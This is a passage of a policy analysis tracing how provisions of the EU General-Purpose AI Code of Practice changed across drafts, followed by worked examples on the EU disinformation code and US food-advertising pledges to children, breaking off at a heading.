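Testing after release caused less conflict. The chairs noted that few respondents had objected to it in the first draft. The final text gives outside evaluators free access to the most capable released version of a model and to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe. The provider must not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and it normally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. The second draft had suggested a notification period of 60 days. The final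 text is therefore somewhat more favorable to outside evaluators, even though providers had objected to broad access.

### The list of systemic risks

The first draft listed six systemic risks: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; automated AI research; large-scale manipulation; and large-scale discrimination. The second draft treated automated AI research as part of the loss of human oversight, which left five. The final text removed discrimination from the list, leaving four "specified" risks.

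Providers must analyse the four specified risks and define measurable levels of danger for them. For other risks, they must draw on a list of examples that includes discrimination, privacy, freedom of expression, democratic processes and child sexual abuse material, and decide which meet the legal definition of systemic risk. If a provider concludes that discrimination does not, it need not test for it under the safety chapter, although it must describe to the AI Office how it identified its risks. This treatment of discrimination is weaker than the second draft's but firmer than the third's, which made the risk optional.

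Corporate Europe Observatory found that Google and Microsoft used identical wording to urge member states to make discrimination an optional risk. When the third draft did so, civil society groups and lawmakers protested. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a member of three of the four working groups, told the AI Office that the draft moved further from the spirit of the Act and from the protection of fundamental rights. The final text partly restored this protection, which fits lawmaker Brando Benifei's claim that Parliament had secured provisions on fundamental rights.

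The identical wording is good evidence that Google and Microsoft coordinated or copied from a common source, such as a trade association's paper. To show that the companies caused the change, one would also want to find their wording in the third draft, or a note from the chairs mentioning their argument.

The rival explanation is that the Act did not support the duty. Article 3 defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. A small, old model can also discriminate against job applicants, so the risk is arguably not specific to the most capable models. The second draft attributed discrimination to "model propensities" (a model's tendencies) rather than its capabilities. In the same draft, before the companies could have commented on it, the AI Office warned that the list of risks might belong in the Office's own guidelines because the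 definition had to apply uniformly to all providers.

But the same article lists negative effects on fundamental rights among those that can make a risk systemic. Loss of control, which stayed on the list, also depends partly on a model's tendencies, such as a tendency to deceive. A strict reading of "specific to" might have removed parts of the manipulation risk too, since people can spread propaganda with weak models. The chairs had avoided that problem in the second draft by explicitly tying manipulation to high-impact capabilities, and could perhaps have done the same for discrimination. The legal argument therefore gave them a respectable reason to downgrade discrimination but did not force them to.

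Not everyone who criticised the list wanted it longer. Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available AI models, complained in *EU AI Act*, its comments on the third draft, that the draft enshrined two of the most problematic categories of systemic risk while reducing transparency. Counting only removals would miss this kind of disagreement, in which a participant thinks the drafters kept the wrong provisions.

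### Performance indicators and regular reviews

The first draft promised key performance indicators, which measure whether a company has kept its commitments. The safety part of the second draft included nearly 50, many with numerical targets. For example, large providers were to spend 10% of their research hours on exploratory safety research. For the highest risks, they were to spend 75% as many engineering hours on drawing out a model's full abilities during tests as on their largest internal non-safety project.

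The chairs had described these indicators as preliminary. In the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, they removed all of them and wrote that they had "sharpened the reporting Commitments" instead. They did not record who had asked for this change. Article 56 of the Act does mention key performance indicators, but only "as appropriate".

Some of the indicators deserved to be removed. One required that a company's reviews of its own safety framework "yield a positive result", which would have rewarded companies for reviewing themselves leniently. Another measured the share of business customers who reported useful evidence about the highest risks, a figure that providers could not fully control. A third measured the share of working hours spent on safety research, which is a weak measure of the research's quality.

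The final code still contains some numbers, however. Under it, a provider must give the AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and an appropriate length for most evaluations is at least 20 business days. Both figures are easier to check than a share of staff time and harder to meet through creative accounting. Removing all of the nearly 50 indicators was therefore a smaller loss than it appears, though nothing replaced the targets for how much companies should invest in safety.

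The required frequency of framework reviews went up and then down. The first draft required companies to assess each year whether their framework was adequate and whether they were following it. The second draft required this twice a year. Industry commenters asked for updates after major changes in risk instead of on a fixed schedule. The final text combines the two approaches, requiring companies to review the framework every 12 months, or sooner if they have reason to think that it no longer works or that they are not following it.

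A year is a long time for a framework that may have to cover several generations of models. The final text no longer applies the six-month interval to the framework, but it partly makes up for this by separately requiring companies to update the model reports for their most capable models every six months. A company can skip the update if the model has not changed, if a more capable one will replace it within a month, or if the model is similarly safe to a reference model.

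### Incidents and whistleblowers

Incident reporting is the clearest case of a provision that became stronger. Article 55 of the Act requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the early drafts largely repeated this phrase. Respondents to the first draft supported the commitment but wanted to know what counted as an incident and how to report one. The chairs could therefore add detail without much resistance.

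| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft or escape of model weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

The deadlines of 2, 10 and 15 days match those that Article 73 of the Act sets for similar incidents with high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, so the drafters had a model in the same law. They also restored breaches of fundamental-rights law to the incidents that companies should focus on identifying, after the second draft had left them out, and raised the minimum time for keeping records from 12 months to five years.

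The time limit starts when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement, so a company that investigates slowly gets more time. The first draft also covered near-misses, but the second only encouraged companies to report them, and the final text mentions them mainly as background information and as a reason to review a framework or model report.

The third draft narrowed the code's whistleblower protections. The second draft had committed companies with more than 50 employees to set up reporting channels and protect people who used them, in line with the EU's whistleblower directive. Various stakeholders had asked the chairs to restate the directive's most important duties. The third draft only committed companies not to retaliate against workers who gave the authorities information about systemic risks, and to tell workers each year about any AI Office mailbox for such information.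 The Ada Lovelace Institute complained that the protections seemed to have been "stripped back".

In the final text, Samwald and colleagues give non-retaliation as one example of what indicates a "healthy risk culture", which companies must promote. The provision scores 0 on the six-question scale because a company could argue that it promotes a healthy culture in other ways. Workers still have legal protection under the directive, but Article 87 of the Act applies the directive to reports of infringements. The third draft clearly promised non-retaliation to an engineer who believes that a model is dangerous but not that the company has broken the law. That promise is much less certain in the final text.

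It is unclear who wanted this change. The chairs may have thought it pointless to repeat an existing law, or companies may have objected to a promise wider than the directive. The second explanation would be more worrying, but the texts are consistent with both.

### Security, shared tools and the decision to stop

Participants had asked the chairs to make the security measures more concrete, so the second draft named RAND SL3. The final text no longer requires SL3 by name and lets each company set its own "Security Goal". This is a smaller concession than it looks, because under the glossary's definition the goal must cover attackers comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. That is essentially RAND's own description of the outside attackers that SL3 should stop. The goal must also cover insiders and any other attackers the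 company expects.

The code therefore kept most of the minimum security level's requirements but dropped its label. Although an auditor can no longer simply compare a company with RAND's benchmark, an appendix lists specific measures, such as encrypting model weights and checking the background of staff with access to them. A company can replace a listed measure with an alternative that achieves the same objective.

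The provision on research into stronger security fared worse. In the second draft, companies were only "encouraged" to advance research on defences at RAND SL4 or above if they expected attacks by states. The third draft called on them to achieve higher levels. The final text has no commitment to such research, although a company that expects attacks by a state has to include that state in its security goal. A company could avoid this requirement by not expecting such attacks, but a leading developer would find that hard to justify.

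The provision on sharing tools also started out weak. The first draft had signatories "strive" to make their best safety evaluations widely available. The second turned this into a commitment to share best practice, with a suggested target of ten recipients for large companies. In the final preamble, signatories merely recognise the advantages of sharing. No organised group appears to have prioritised this provision, perhaps because it would mainly have benefited small developers and evaluators with other concerns.

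The publication requirement had more defenders, but its opponents were also more determined. After the first draft, providers told the chairs that publishing their model reports was too burdensome and went beyond the AI Act. The second draft let them redact more and publish shorter documents instead of the full reports. The chairs noted that companies typically published such documents with their models anyway. Even so, the final text requires only summaries, and only if they are necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. Members of the European Parliament protested against this loss of public transparency.

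Providers must give the AI Office their full frameworks and model reports, which is much more than the public gets. The chairs also made a concession on when reports are due. The first draft required them before the decision to release a model, but providers feared that this implied a need for approval, so the second draft made them due at release. The final text keeps that rule and lets a provider acting in good faith submit the full report up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim version without delay.

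One provision became much firmer but attracted little attention. The first two drafts required companies to describe the conditions under which they would not proceed with a model. In the final text, signatories "will only proceed" with developing, releasing or using a model if its systemic risks are acceptable. Each company writes its own criteria for what is acceptable, though it has to justify them to the AI Office and include a safety margin. So although the promise could stop a product worth billions, a company has more control over what it costs than over the cost of an outside test.

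### Six possible explanations

Five features might help a provision survive: a basis in the Act's text, existing practice at some firms, low cost, a precise technical standard to cite, and organised support until the end. United opposition by large firms might make survival less likely.

The table compares each provision's final version with its strictest earlier draft. "Partly" under opposition means that several large companies or providers in general objected, but there is no evidence that all of them did. The entries are one person's judgements, and many are "unclear" because most of the comments are not public.

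| Provision | Outcome | Basis in the Act | Existing practice | Low cost | Precise standard | United opposition | Support until the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Firmer | Yes | Unclear | Yes | Yes | No | Unclear |
| Decision to stop | Firmer | Yes | Yes | Unclear | No | Unclear | Unclear |
| External evaluation | Mostly kept | Partly | Yes | No | No | Partly | Yes |
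| Minimum security | Mostly kept | Yes | Unclear | No | Yes | Unclear | Unclear |
| Framework reviews | Half as often | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Unclear |
| Discrimination | Weaker | Disputed | Yes | Unclear | No | Partly | Yes |
| Whistleblowers | Weaker | Yes, but not in Article 55 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Partly |
| Publication | Weaker | No | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Yes |
| Performance indicators | Removed | Partly | No | No | No | Unclear | Unclear |
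| Sharing tools | Removed | No | Yes | No | No | Unclear | Unclear |
| Research on stronger security | Removed | No | Unclear | No | Yes | Unclear | Unclear |

A basis in the Act fits the outcomes best, but only if it is in an article the code had to cover. Article 55, one of those articles, requires providers to evaluate models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and ensure adequate cybersecurity. The four provisions at the top of the table each spell out one of these duties. Whistleblower protection has its basis in Article 87 and performance indicators in Article 56, but the code did not have to cover either article. This distinction is partly hindsight, since nobody would have known to look for it before seeing the results.

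External evaluation is a less clear case. Article 55 requires evaluation but doesn't require outsiders to do it, so the chairs could legally have let providers decide whether to use external evaluators.

Low cost is a poor predictor of which provisions survived drafting. Protecting whistleblowers and publishing existing documents would cost companies little, but both provisions became weaker. The provisions for external evaluation and strong security mostly survived, although they cost much more. Cost may still have influenced details such as the exemption for models similar to earlier ones.

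Existing practice does not guarantee that a provision will survive either. Leading companies already published reports on their models, yet the duty to publish still shrank. A company may do something by choice and still resist a duty to do it, because a duty removes the option of stopping. But existing practice probably helped the provision on external evaluation, since providers could hardly call such evaluation impossible when some of them had promised it in 2023.

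A precise standard seems to help drafters word a provision more than it helps keep the provision in the code. The drafters took figures for incident reports from the deadlines in Article 73, and RAND's description of attackers stayed in the text after the reference to its benchmark was removed. But the whistleblower directive was also precise, and it did not stay in the commitments. External evaluation did stay, although there was no agreed standard for how to do it.

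The effects of opposition and legal basis are very hard to separate, because the companies' most common objection was that a measure went beyond the Act. When the chairs weakened the duty to publish, they may have agreed with this argument, or they may have feared losing signatures. The best test would be a measure that had a firm basis in Article 55 but was opposed by all the large companies, or one that had no legal basis but that none of them minded. Sharing tools might be an example of the second kind, but the record does not show how strongly companies felt about it.

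The effect of organised support is hard to judge for a similar reason. None of the three provisions that disappeared had a visible campaign behind it. The provisions on discrimination and publication did, and they were weakened but not removed. Support may therefore have stopped the drafters from deleting them. But campaigners may also have avoided provisions that already looked lost or unimportant.

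External evaluation is the most informative row because three of the six features counted against it: high cost, no precise standard and opposition from providers. In its favour were existing practice, organised support and some help from the Act's preamble. It is impossible to tell from one row which of these mattered most, and the chairs' own conviction could also explain the outcome. Publication also had existing practice and organised support but did worse, so those two features were evidently not enough on their own.

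The eleven rows also can't be treated as separate experiments, because the same chairs wrote all the provisions in the same months and may have traded one against another. For example, if they gave up performance indicators to keep external evaluation, both outcomes have the same cause, which comparing the rows would not reveal.

### The safety chapter since August 2026

The Commission's enforcement powers date from 2 August 2026. As artificialintelligenceact.eu explains, they include requests for information, access to models and recalls.

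In November, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about recent safety incidents. Its questions overlap with what Commitment 9 requires in an incident report, such as the resulting harm and what the company has done about it. This doesn't mean that either company had failed to report. The events might not have met the definition of a serious incident, or the Commission might have wanted more information than the first reports contained.

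The questions also concern the commitment's scope. The commitment covers a model's "entire lifecycle", including development before release, so a serious cyberattack by a model that a company is still testing could trigger the five-day deadline. A company might reply that an event outside the EU is not the AI Office's concern, which would explain why the Commission asked where the effects occurred.

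Commitment 8, on responsibility for risk within a company, leaves more to interpretation, and a Commission study of October 2026 examines how to interpret it. The commitment offers a fairly clear way to comply. A board committee or independent body oversees systemic risk, and senior executives manage it. Another executive, who must not also run research or products, supports and monitors their work. Someone else then assures the board that the system works. "Appropriate" resources and a "healthy" culture are harder to interpret. The glossary helps a little by defining "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk, so a company can't define the word however it likes.

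How the AI Office interprets this commitment matters for whistleblowers because non-retaliation is now one of its examples. If the office normally expects companies to follow the examples, a company that punished an engineer for warning the authorities would have trouble showing that it had a healthy culture. If the office treats them as suggestions, the promise in the third draft has effectively been dropped. A study alone cannot settle the question, because it neither amends the code nor binds a court.

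External evaluation will be harder for outsiders to judge. Both exemptions in Appendix 3.5 begin with a provider's declaration about itself, and civil society groups criticised this kind of weakness in their open letter. The AI Office receives the justification for each exemption, so it could publish annual figures on how many models had an outside evaluation, how many qualified as similarly safe, and how many went without an evaluation because the provider had appointed nobody. These figures would show whether the exemptions are rare or routine, without revealing trade secrets.

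## Worked example: the EU disinformation code from 2018 to 2025

The EU published two versions of its code on online disinformation, in 2018 and 2022. Both deal with the same problem, and Google, Meta, Microsoft, TikTok and Twitter signed both, although Microsoft and TikTok joined the first one late. But the drafting procedure changed a great deal, so the two versions allow a before-and-after comparison that the successive drafts of the EU AI Code do not.

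### 2018: platforms write and outsiders comment

The European Commission set up an expert group of 39 people on "fake news" in January 2018. According to Oleart and Bouza García's *From self to co-regulation in the EU's approach to disinformation*, its members included seven academics, seven journalists, six representatives of large technology companies and four fact-checkers. The group recommended a code of practice and advised that most responses should not involve regulation. Monique Goyens, the head of the European consumer organisation BEUC, voted against the group's report because it ignored the advertising money that platforms earn when people read and share false stories. The later code was meant to cut off advertising revenue for people who spread disinformation, but it did not address the platforms' own business model.

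To draft the code, the Commission convened a forum with two groups. Platforms, advertisers and their trade associations formed a working group, which wrote the text. Representatives of the media, civil society, fact-checkers and academics formed a Sounding Board, which could only comment.

The working group delivered a draft on 17 July. According to the European Commission's *A draft code of practice on online disinformation* (2018), the Sounding Board asked for concrete commitments, clarity about who was committing to what, measurable indicators and a way to deal with breaches. In *The Sounding Board's Unanimous Final Opinion on the So-Called Code of Practice* (2018), dated 24 September, the board's members still found "no clear and meaningful commitments", no measurable objectives and no enforcement tool, and they refused to call the text self-regulation. Two days later the Commission announced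 that the industry had agreed on the code, and published the opinion alongside it.

The *EU Code of Practice on Disinformation* has 15 commitments on conduct, followed by six on reporting and review.

| Area | Commitments | What signatories promised |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising revenue | 1 | Policies to disrupt the money that deceptive accounts and sites earn |
| Political and issue advertising | 2–4 | Keep advertisements distinguishable from news; enable disclosure of political advertising; use "reasonable efforts" to find ways to disclose issue advertising |
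| Fake accounts and bots | 5–6 | Enforce policies on identity and bots; publish a policy on impermissible automation |
| Users | 7–11 | Invest in tools for judging news, in ranking authoritative information and in showing diverse views; support media literacy; encourage tools that explain why people see an advertisement |
| Research | 12–15 | Support efforts to track disinformation; not discourage good-faith research; encourage research; hold an annual event |

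Much of this was optional in practice. Signatories chose the commitments that suited their services. Disclosure of political advertising "could include" the sponsor's identity and the amount spent, so a platform could leave out both. Under Commitment 2, companies promised only to keep obeying existing rules. The section on key performance indicators mostly required companies to publish an annual report, and they could decide what went into it.

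The Sounding Board exaggerated slightly. Commitment 6, under which platforms publish a policy on bots, scores 4 on the six-question scale (VUTO), the same as the duty to follow robots.txt in the EU AI Code. But none of the 15 commitments has a numerical target or a penalty, so the board was right that outsiders would have trouble measuring progress.

### 2022: a wider group and an honest broker

The Commission assessed the code in 2020 and reached some of the same conclusions as the Sounding Board. *Questions and Answers*, which the Commission published with the 2022 code, lists the failings. Platforms had applied the code inconsistently and incompletely, and the commitments had gaps. There was no proper monitoring, no commitment on data for researchers, and too little participation, especially from the advertising sector.

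In May 2021 the Commission published detailed guidance on how to fix these problems. The existing signatories began redrafting soon afterwards, and the Commission called on other organisations to join them. By December, 26 "prospective signatories" had joined the drafting, according to the European Commission's *Revision of the Code of Practice* (2021). PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Strengthened Code of practice on disinformation* gives the end of 2021 as the original target for the new text. The Commission moved the date to March 2022, but the signatories presented the code on 16 June.

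Unlike in 2018, a charity or fact-checking organisation could help write the text if it was willing to consider signing it and taking on commitments of its own. This brought outsiders into the drafting but offered less to groups that rejected the whole approach. BEUC, which had sat on the Sounding Board, is not on the Commission's list of the first signatories, and neither is any newspaper publisher or broadcaster. Reporters Without Borders is on the list, although it later walked out of the drafting of the EU AI Code.

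The revision also had a kind of independent chair. The European Commission's *Disinformation* (2022) names Oreste Pollicino, a professor of constitutional law at Bocconi University, as the "honest broker". He and the consultancy Valdani, Vicari and Associates facilitated the drafting under contract to the signatories. The Commission does not say how the signatories chose them or how much they paid.

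As an honest broker, Pollicino had less power than the chairs who wrote the EU AI Code. Pollicino worked for the parties and helped them agree on their own text. An honest broker can make sure that a small fact-checking organisation is heard, but probably cannot insist on a measure that Google and Meta both reject. The disinformation code is therefore at best weak evidence for letting independent experts write the text, although Zenner and Kutterer cited it when they argued for independent chairs of the EU AI Code.

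The new code had 34 signatories at launch. Ten had signed the old code and 24 were new, including four fact-checking organisations and four civil society and research groups. The new code contains 44 commitments and 128 measures (Pingen 2022, *The Strengthened Code of Practice on Disinformation*). The rise from 15 to 44 commitments overstates the change, because 11 of the 44 concern how the code itself is run. Without those, the number rose to 33, and some of these apply only to fact-checkers or researchers.

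The improvement in precision mattered more. Most measures came with reporting requirements that specified what a platform had to describe and which figures it had to supply, often for each country. The largest platforms had to report every six months. Signatories also set up a public website for the reports and a permanent task-force, which the Commission chairs.

The commitment on researchers' access to data was stronger in the 2022 code than in the 2018 code. In 2018, platforms promised to share datasets "if relevant and possible", which scores 1 on the six-question scale. Under Commitment 27 of the 2022 code, they promised to give vetted researchers the data they need to study disinformation, and to help develop and fund an independent body to do the vetting. They also had to report publicly how much they paid towards the body. This scores 3 because it uses a firm verb, has no qualifier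 and lets outsiders check compliance.

### Why the procedure cannot take all the credit

Too much changed between 2018 and 2022 to attribute the stronger text to the wider group of drafters.

| | 2018 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Drafters | Platforms and advertising bodies | The same, plus smaller platforms, fact-checkers, civil society and technology firms |
| Role of outside groups | Comments from a separate board | Part of the drafting, as prospective signatories |
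| Facilitator | None named | A consultancy and an honest broker |
| Commission's instructions | Nine objectives | Detailed guidance based on an assessment |
| Time | Five months from the Commission's plan to the code | About a year |
| Experience | None | Almost four years with the first code |
| Law | No bill on platforms' systemic risks | Digital Services Act newly agreed |
| Events | European elections ahead | The pandemic and the war in Ukraine |

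The Digital Services Act could explain much of the improvement on its own. It obliges platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to reduce systemic risks, and when the revision began, the Commission said it wanted the code to become part of the Act's framework. At the launch, Commissioner Thierry Breton warned that very large platforms could face fines of up to 6% of global turnover if they repeatedly broke the code and did not reduce their risks properly. A company that expects a general legal duty anyway has good reason to help write the detailed version.

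The Commission's guidance may also have mattered more than the newcomers did. The Commission credits wider participation with producing "more robust and tailored commitments", but adds that these cover all the areas it had identified in its guidance. The newcomers may mostly have filled in the details of decisions the Commission had already made.

Oleart and Bouza García argue that the platforms largely wrote both versions of the code. A Microsoft representative told them that companies had to be closely involved because they know which metrics are technically possible. The study draws on 45 interviews and 167 responses to public consultations, so it is good evidence of what companies wanted from EU policy. But it does not follow individual measures through the drafting, so it can't show how much the fact-checkers or charities changed the text.

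The chapter on fact-checking is a likely place to see any difference the wider group made. The 2018 code barely mentioned fact-checkers. In 2022 platforms committed to using fact-checkers' work in every member state and language and to cooperating with them on a financially sustainable basis. Four fact-checking organisations took part in the revision, and platforms seem unlikely to have volunteered such a chapter. But the Commission also wanted more fact-checking. Comparing drafts from before and after the fact-checkers joined could help separate the two influences, but the signatories did not publish a series of drafts like those of the EU AI Code. Interface's *Soft Law, Hard Risks?* (2025) names opaque drafting as a general weakness of codes under the Digital Services Act.

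### 2025: audits arrive and platforms withdraw

On 13 February 2025, at the signatories' request, the Commission and the board of national regulators endorsed the code as a code of conduct under the Digital Services Act. Since this took effect on 1 July 2025, independent auditors have had to check every year whether the largest platforms keep the commitments they signed. The code has also become a benchmark for judging whether those platforms reduce disinformation risks as the Act requires.

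Before the change, the platforms reviewed the code again and decided which measures to keep. The Commission published their new lists on 22 January. Democracy Reporting International, a Berlin organisation that has been a signatory since 2023, compared the lists with those of 2022 in its *Analysis of CoP Commitments*.

The organisation counted subscriptions by adding up the measures that each of 11 services owned by Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok had signed. A measure that both Facebook and YouTube signed counts twice. The total fell from 855 to 586, although the code still contained every measure. The average per service fell from about 78 measures to 53, out of 132 available by the organisation's count.

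| Section of the code | Subscriptions in 2022 | Subscriptions in 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checking | 73 | 26 | −64% |
| Political advertising | 105 | 47 | −55% |
| Research | 82 | 39 | −52% |
| Advertising revenue | 73 | 45 | −38% |
| Users | 110 | 74 | −33% |
| Monitoring of the code | 145 | 111 | −23% |
| Fake accounts and manipulation | 47 | 42 | −11% |
| Public website for reports | 154 | 139 | −10% |
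| Task-force | 66 | 63 | −5% |
| **Total** | **855** | **586** | **−31%** |

The organisation made small corrections in its full report, *Big tech is backing out of commitments countering disinformation*. The corrected figures add up to 845 and 581, still a fall of 31%.

Even so, the total understates the loss, because platforms mostly kept the measures for running the code, which cover monitoring, the website and the task-force. In the other six sections, subscriptions fell by 44%, from 490 to 273. More than half of the subscriptions that remained in 2025 were to administrative measures.

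The fall in subscriptions to the political advertising measures was less serious than it looks. TikTok and Google's advertising business accounted for 48 of the 58 lost subscriptions, as each dropped all 24 of its measures. Both argued that the measures no longer applied to them because they do not allow political advertisements. Google had decided to stop carrying such advertisements in the EU before new rules on them took effect in October 2025. The argument is reasonable up to a point, but a platform still has to enforce a ban. Democracy Reporting International found that political actors had got around TikTok's ban during elections in Romania, and wanted platforms to report how many political advertisements they remove and how quickly. TikTok said it would try to keep publishing enforcement figures.

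The platforms had weaker reasons for leaving the chapter on fact-checking. YouTube and Google Search dropped every measure in it as not "relevant, pertinent and practicable" for them. They said they had other ways to help users judge accuracy but named none in the document. LinkedIn and Bing also dropped the whole chapter. LinkedIn called the measures disproportionate to its risk profile, but had rated election misinformation a high risk in its own 2024 assessment.

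Facebook and Instagram kept most of the fact-checking measures but said the measures would remain under review, because Mark Zuckerberg had just announced that Meta would end its fact-checking programme in the United States. TikTok kept some measures only on condition that similar platforms did the same, so if Meta leaves the chapter, TikTok can leave too without breaking its commitments.

LinkedIn also objected that terms such as "media literacy" and "safe design practices" were hard to audit. Democracy Reporting International replied that each commitment has reporting requirements that make it easier to audit than the Act itself. LinkedIn still had a point about vague wording in general, because a vague promise causes a company little trouble until an outsider has to decide whether the company has kept it.

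The timing suggests that the audits prompted the withdrawals, but the differences between services support this less clearly. WhatsApp and Messenger, which in principle fell outside the Act, dropped only 9% of their measures. Facebook and Instagram, which faced audits, dropped about 15%, while Microsoft's three services each dropped more than half. Company policy therefore seems to have mattered at least as much as legal exposure. Politics may have mattered too, since the new US administration was expected to press for weaker digital rules in Europe.

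The Digital Services Act also gave platforms only modest reasons to stay. A platform that does not take part has to show that it reduces its risks in other ways, but Interface points out that following a code does not create a presumption of compliance. If signatories systematically break a code, the Act lets the Commission and the national regulators "invite" them to take action. Platforms that signed up to detailed commitments therefore accepted a yearly audit of them for an uncertain legal benefit.

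Platforms could choose which measures to sign up to, so they could drop the burdensome ones and remain signatories. A convener who expects a code to gain legal force later should agree on the terms of withdrawal at the start, while companies still want the credit for signing.

Commitment 27, on data for researchers, shows how widely a commitment's strength and coverage can differ. The link to the Act would have earned it a fourth point on the six-question scale, but all the platforms had withdrawn from the commitment by the time that link was made.

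### Did the stronger text change what platforms did?

Platforms had fallen short of the 2022 code well before they cut their commitments. In *But did they really?*, Mündges and Park (2024) graded the first reports under that code, 859 pages in total, on a scale from 1 (poor) to 3 (good). Two coders assessed each section, and the lead authors settled disagreements.

Google averaged 2.1, Meta and TikTok 2.0, and Microsoft 1.9. Twitter got the lowest possible grade on everything and left the code in May 2023, under Elon Musk's ownership. For the other four companies, some or all of the required figures were missing from 58% of the measures that called for them. Some answers did not address what was asked, such as Instagram's report of a campaign about privacy settings and screen time as work on media literacy. TikTok put fake accounts at 0.0067% of its monthly users, which Mündges and Park found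 implausibly low because Meta estimated about 5% for its own platforms.

These grades measure reporting, and a company could report badly on work it did well. But the lowest averages were for research (1.6) and fact-checking (1.7), two of the three sections that platforms cut most in 2025, so platforms may have dropped promises they were not keeping. The European Fact-Checking Standards Network, which represents fact-checking organisations, accused some platforms of ignoring their commitments for years before officially abandoning them, in *The Moment of Truth for the Code of Conduct on Disinformation* (2025). If that is right, the withdrawals changed the platforms' conduct less than the figures suggest. Still, there were some real losses, such as Google's removal of a search feature that displayed fact-checks. The network considered the feature extremely successful.

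*Accountability in name only* (Botan, 2026) compared platforms' reports with a February 2025 survey of 41 fact-checking experts in 21 European countries. The experts assessed 50 agreements between their organisations and platforms. On average, they rated their experience with Meta and Google as good or fair, with Bing as mostly poor, and with TikTok as poor or very poor. The ratings for Bing and TikTok are based on only four agreements each, whereas 36 of the 50 were with Facebook or Instagram.

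Even fact-checkers who liked working with a platform rarely learned whether their work had led to a warning label or reduced a false post's reach. One wrote that the only available data were in the transparency reports, which fact-checkers could not verify. The good ratings for Meta are also poor evidence that the code worked, because Meta started its fact-checking programme in 2016, before either version of the code existed.

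There is better evidence that the code made platforms disclose more. According to Democracy Reporting International, only the reports under the code showed how many researchers had applied for access to public data under the Digital Services Act and how many had received it. It also says that direct contact through the code has led platforms to make timely decisions against disinformation. It gives no example and has an interest as a signatory, but other groups value the contact too. QuotaClimat, a French group that works on climate information, joined in October 2026. *QuotaClimat rejoint le Code de conduite sur la désinformation du DSA* (Torrente, 2026) calls the code the only way for many civil society organisations to deal directly with large platforms.

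It is much harder to say whether the code has reduced the amount of disinformation people in the EU see. Signatories had promised "structural indicators" of its overall effect within nine months of signing, but Mündges and Park found that they had missed the deadline and had no workable proposal. EU DisinfoLab (2026), a non-profit that has long doubted the code, objects that the code defines neither success nor failure. Counts of posts deleted and labels added measure activity, and they can rise simply because there is more disinformation.

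The yearly audits may provide firmer evidence about the commitments that remain. In March 2026, the platforms published their first reports since the change, according to the European Commission's *Code of Conduct on Disinformation* (2026). Scott and Jahangir's *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (2026) reported that the year's audits under the Act were still coming out on 1 December. Interface warned in 2025 that auditors had no standard method for checking codes, so two auditors could judge the same conduct differently. A bad result also does not always change a company's behaviour. Scott and Jahangir report that Pornhub again refused to check the age of all its visitors, and that its auditor rated it non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row.

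## Worked example: codes on advertising food to children

Outsiders can check a code on food advertising more easily than one on disinformation, because they can record the advertisements and read the nutrition labels. How strict such a code is depends largely on its limits on sugar, salt and fat, the age below which it counts someone as a child, and the media it covers. In the United States and the EU, food companies wrote the main codes. In the UK, committees from the advertising industry write the codes, a separate body rules on complaints, and Parliament has since added a law.

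### The American pledges of 2006

In April 2006 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the US health department urged food companies to improve the nutritional quality of what they marketed to children. That November, ten companies and the Council of Better Business Bureaus, a business association that runs several self-regulation programmes, launched the Children's Food and Beverage Advertising Initiative. The *Prepared Statement of the Federal Trade Commission on the Interagency Working Group* (2011) calls the agency's 2006 report "directly responsible" for the launch.

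Companies promised either not to advertise to children under 12 or to advertise only healthier products to them. Each company proposed its own definition of "healthier", which the Council of Better Business Bureaus had to approve. The Council's *General Comments and Comments on the Proposed Nutrition Principles and Marketing Definitions* (2011) lists some gaps in these early criteria. A product could qualify just because it had 25% less sodium or came in a 100-calorie pack, and not every company had a calorie limit.

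### What four federal agencies proposed

In 2009 Congress told the FTC and three other agencies to recommend standards for marketing food to children up to age 17. In April 2011 the agencies published a draft of the standards, which would have been voluntary, as the Interagency Working Group on Food Marketed to Children's *Preliminary Proposed Nutrition Principles to Guide Industry Self-Regulatory Efforts* (2011).

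The draft had two principles. Food marketed to children should contain a meaningful amount of something healthy, such as fruit, whole grain or low-fat milk. It should also stay within limits on saturated fat, trans fat, added sugar and sodium, mostly by 2016.

The agencies derived the sugar limit from federal dietary guidelines, which allowed at most 258 calories a day from solid fats and added sugars in a 2,000-calorie diet. If all 258 calories came from sugar, that would be 64.5 grams. Food labelling rules treat 20% of a daily amount as high, so the agencies set the limit for a standard portion at 20% of 64.5 grams, or about 13 grams. For foods with small portions, the limit applied to 50 grams of the food, so a 30-gram portion of cereal could contain only about 8 grams of added sugar. Before the Initiative, some cereals advertised to children had 15 or 16 grams of sugar per serving. By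 2011 the companies had cut the maximum to 12 grams, and most of the cereals had no more than 10, but many would still have exceeded the agencies' limit.

The draft also covered 20 kinds of marketing, including packaging, sponsorship and celebrity endorsements. Television advertising counted as aimed at children if they made up 30% of the audience, and as aimed at teenagers if they made up 20%. Each threshold was roughly double the group's share of the population.

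One of the industry's objections was clearly right. The draft did not count sugar or fat that occurs naturally in healthy ingredients, so outsiders would have needed a company's recipe to check some products. The agencies acknowledged this in their list of questions. On the six-question scale, the draft's nutrient limits score only 3 (UTD), because they are worded as what food "should" contain, outsiders could not always check compliance, and a breach had no consequence.

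### How the industry responded

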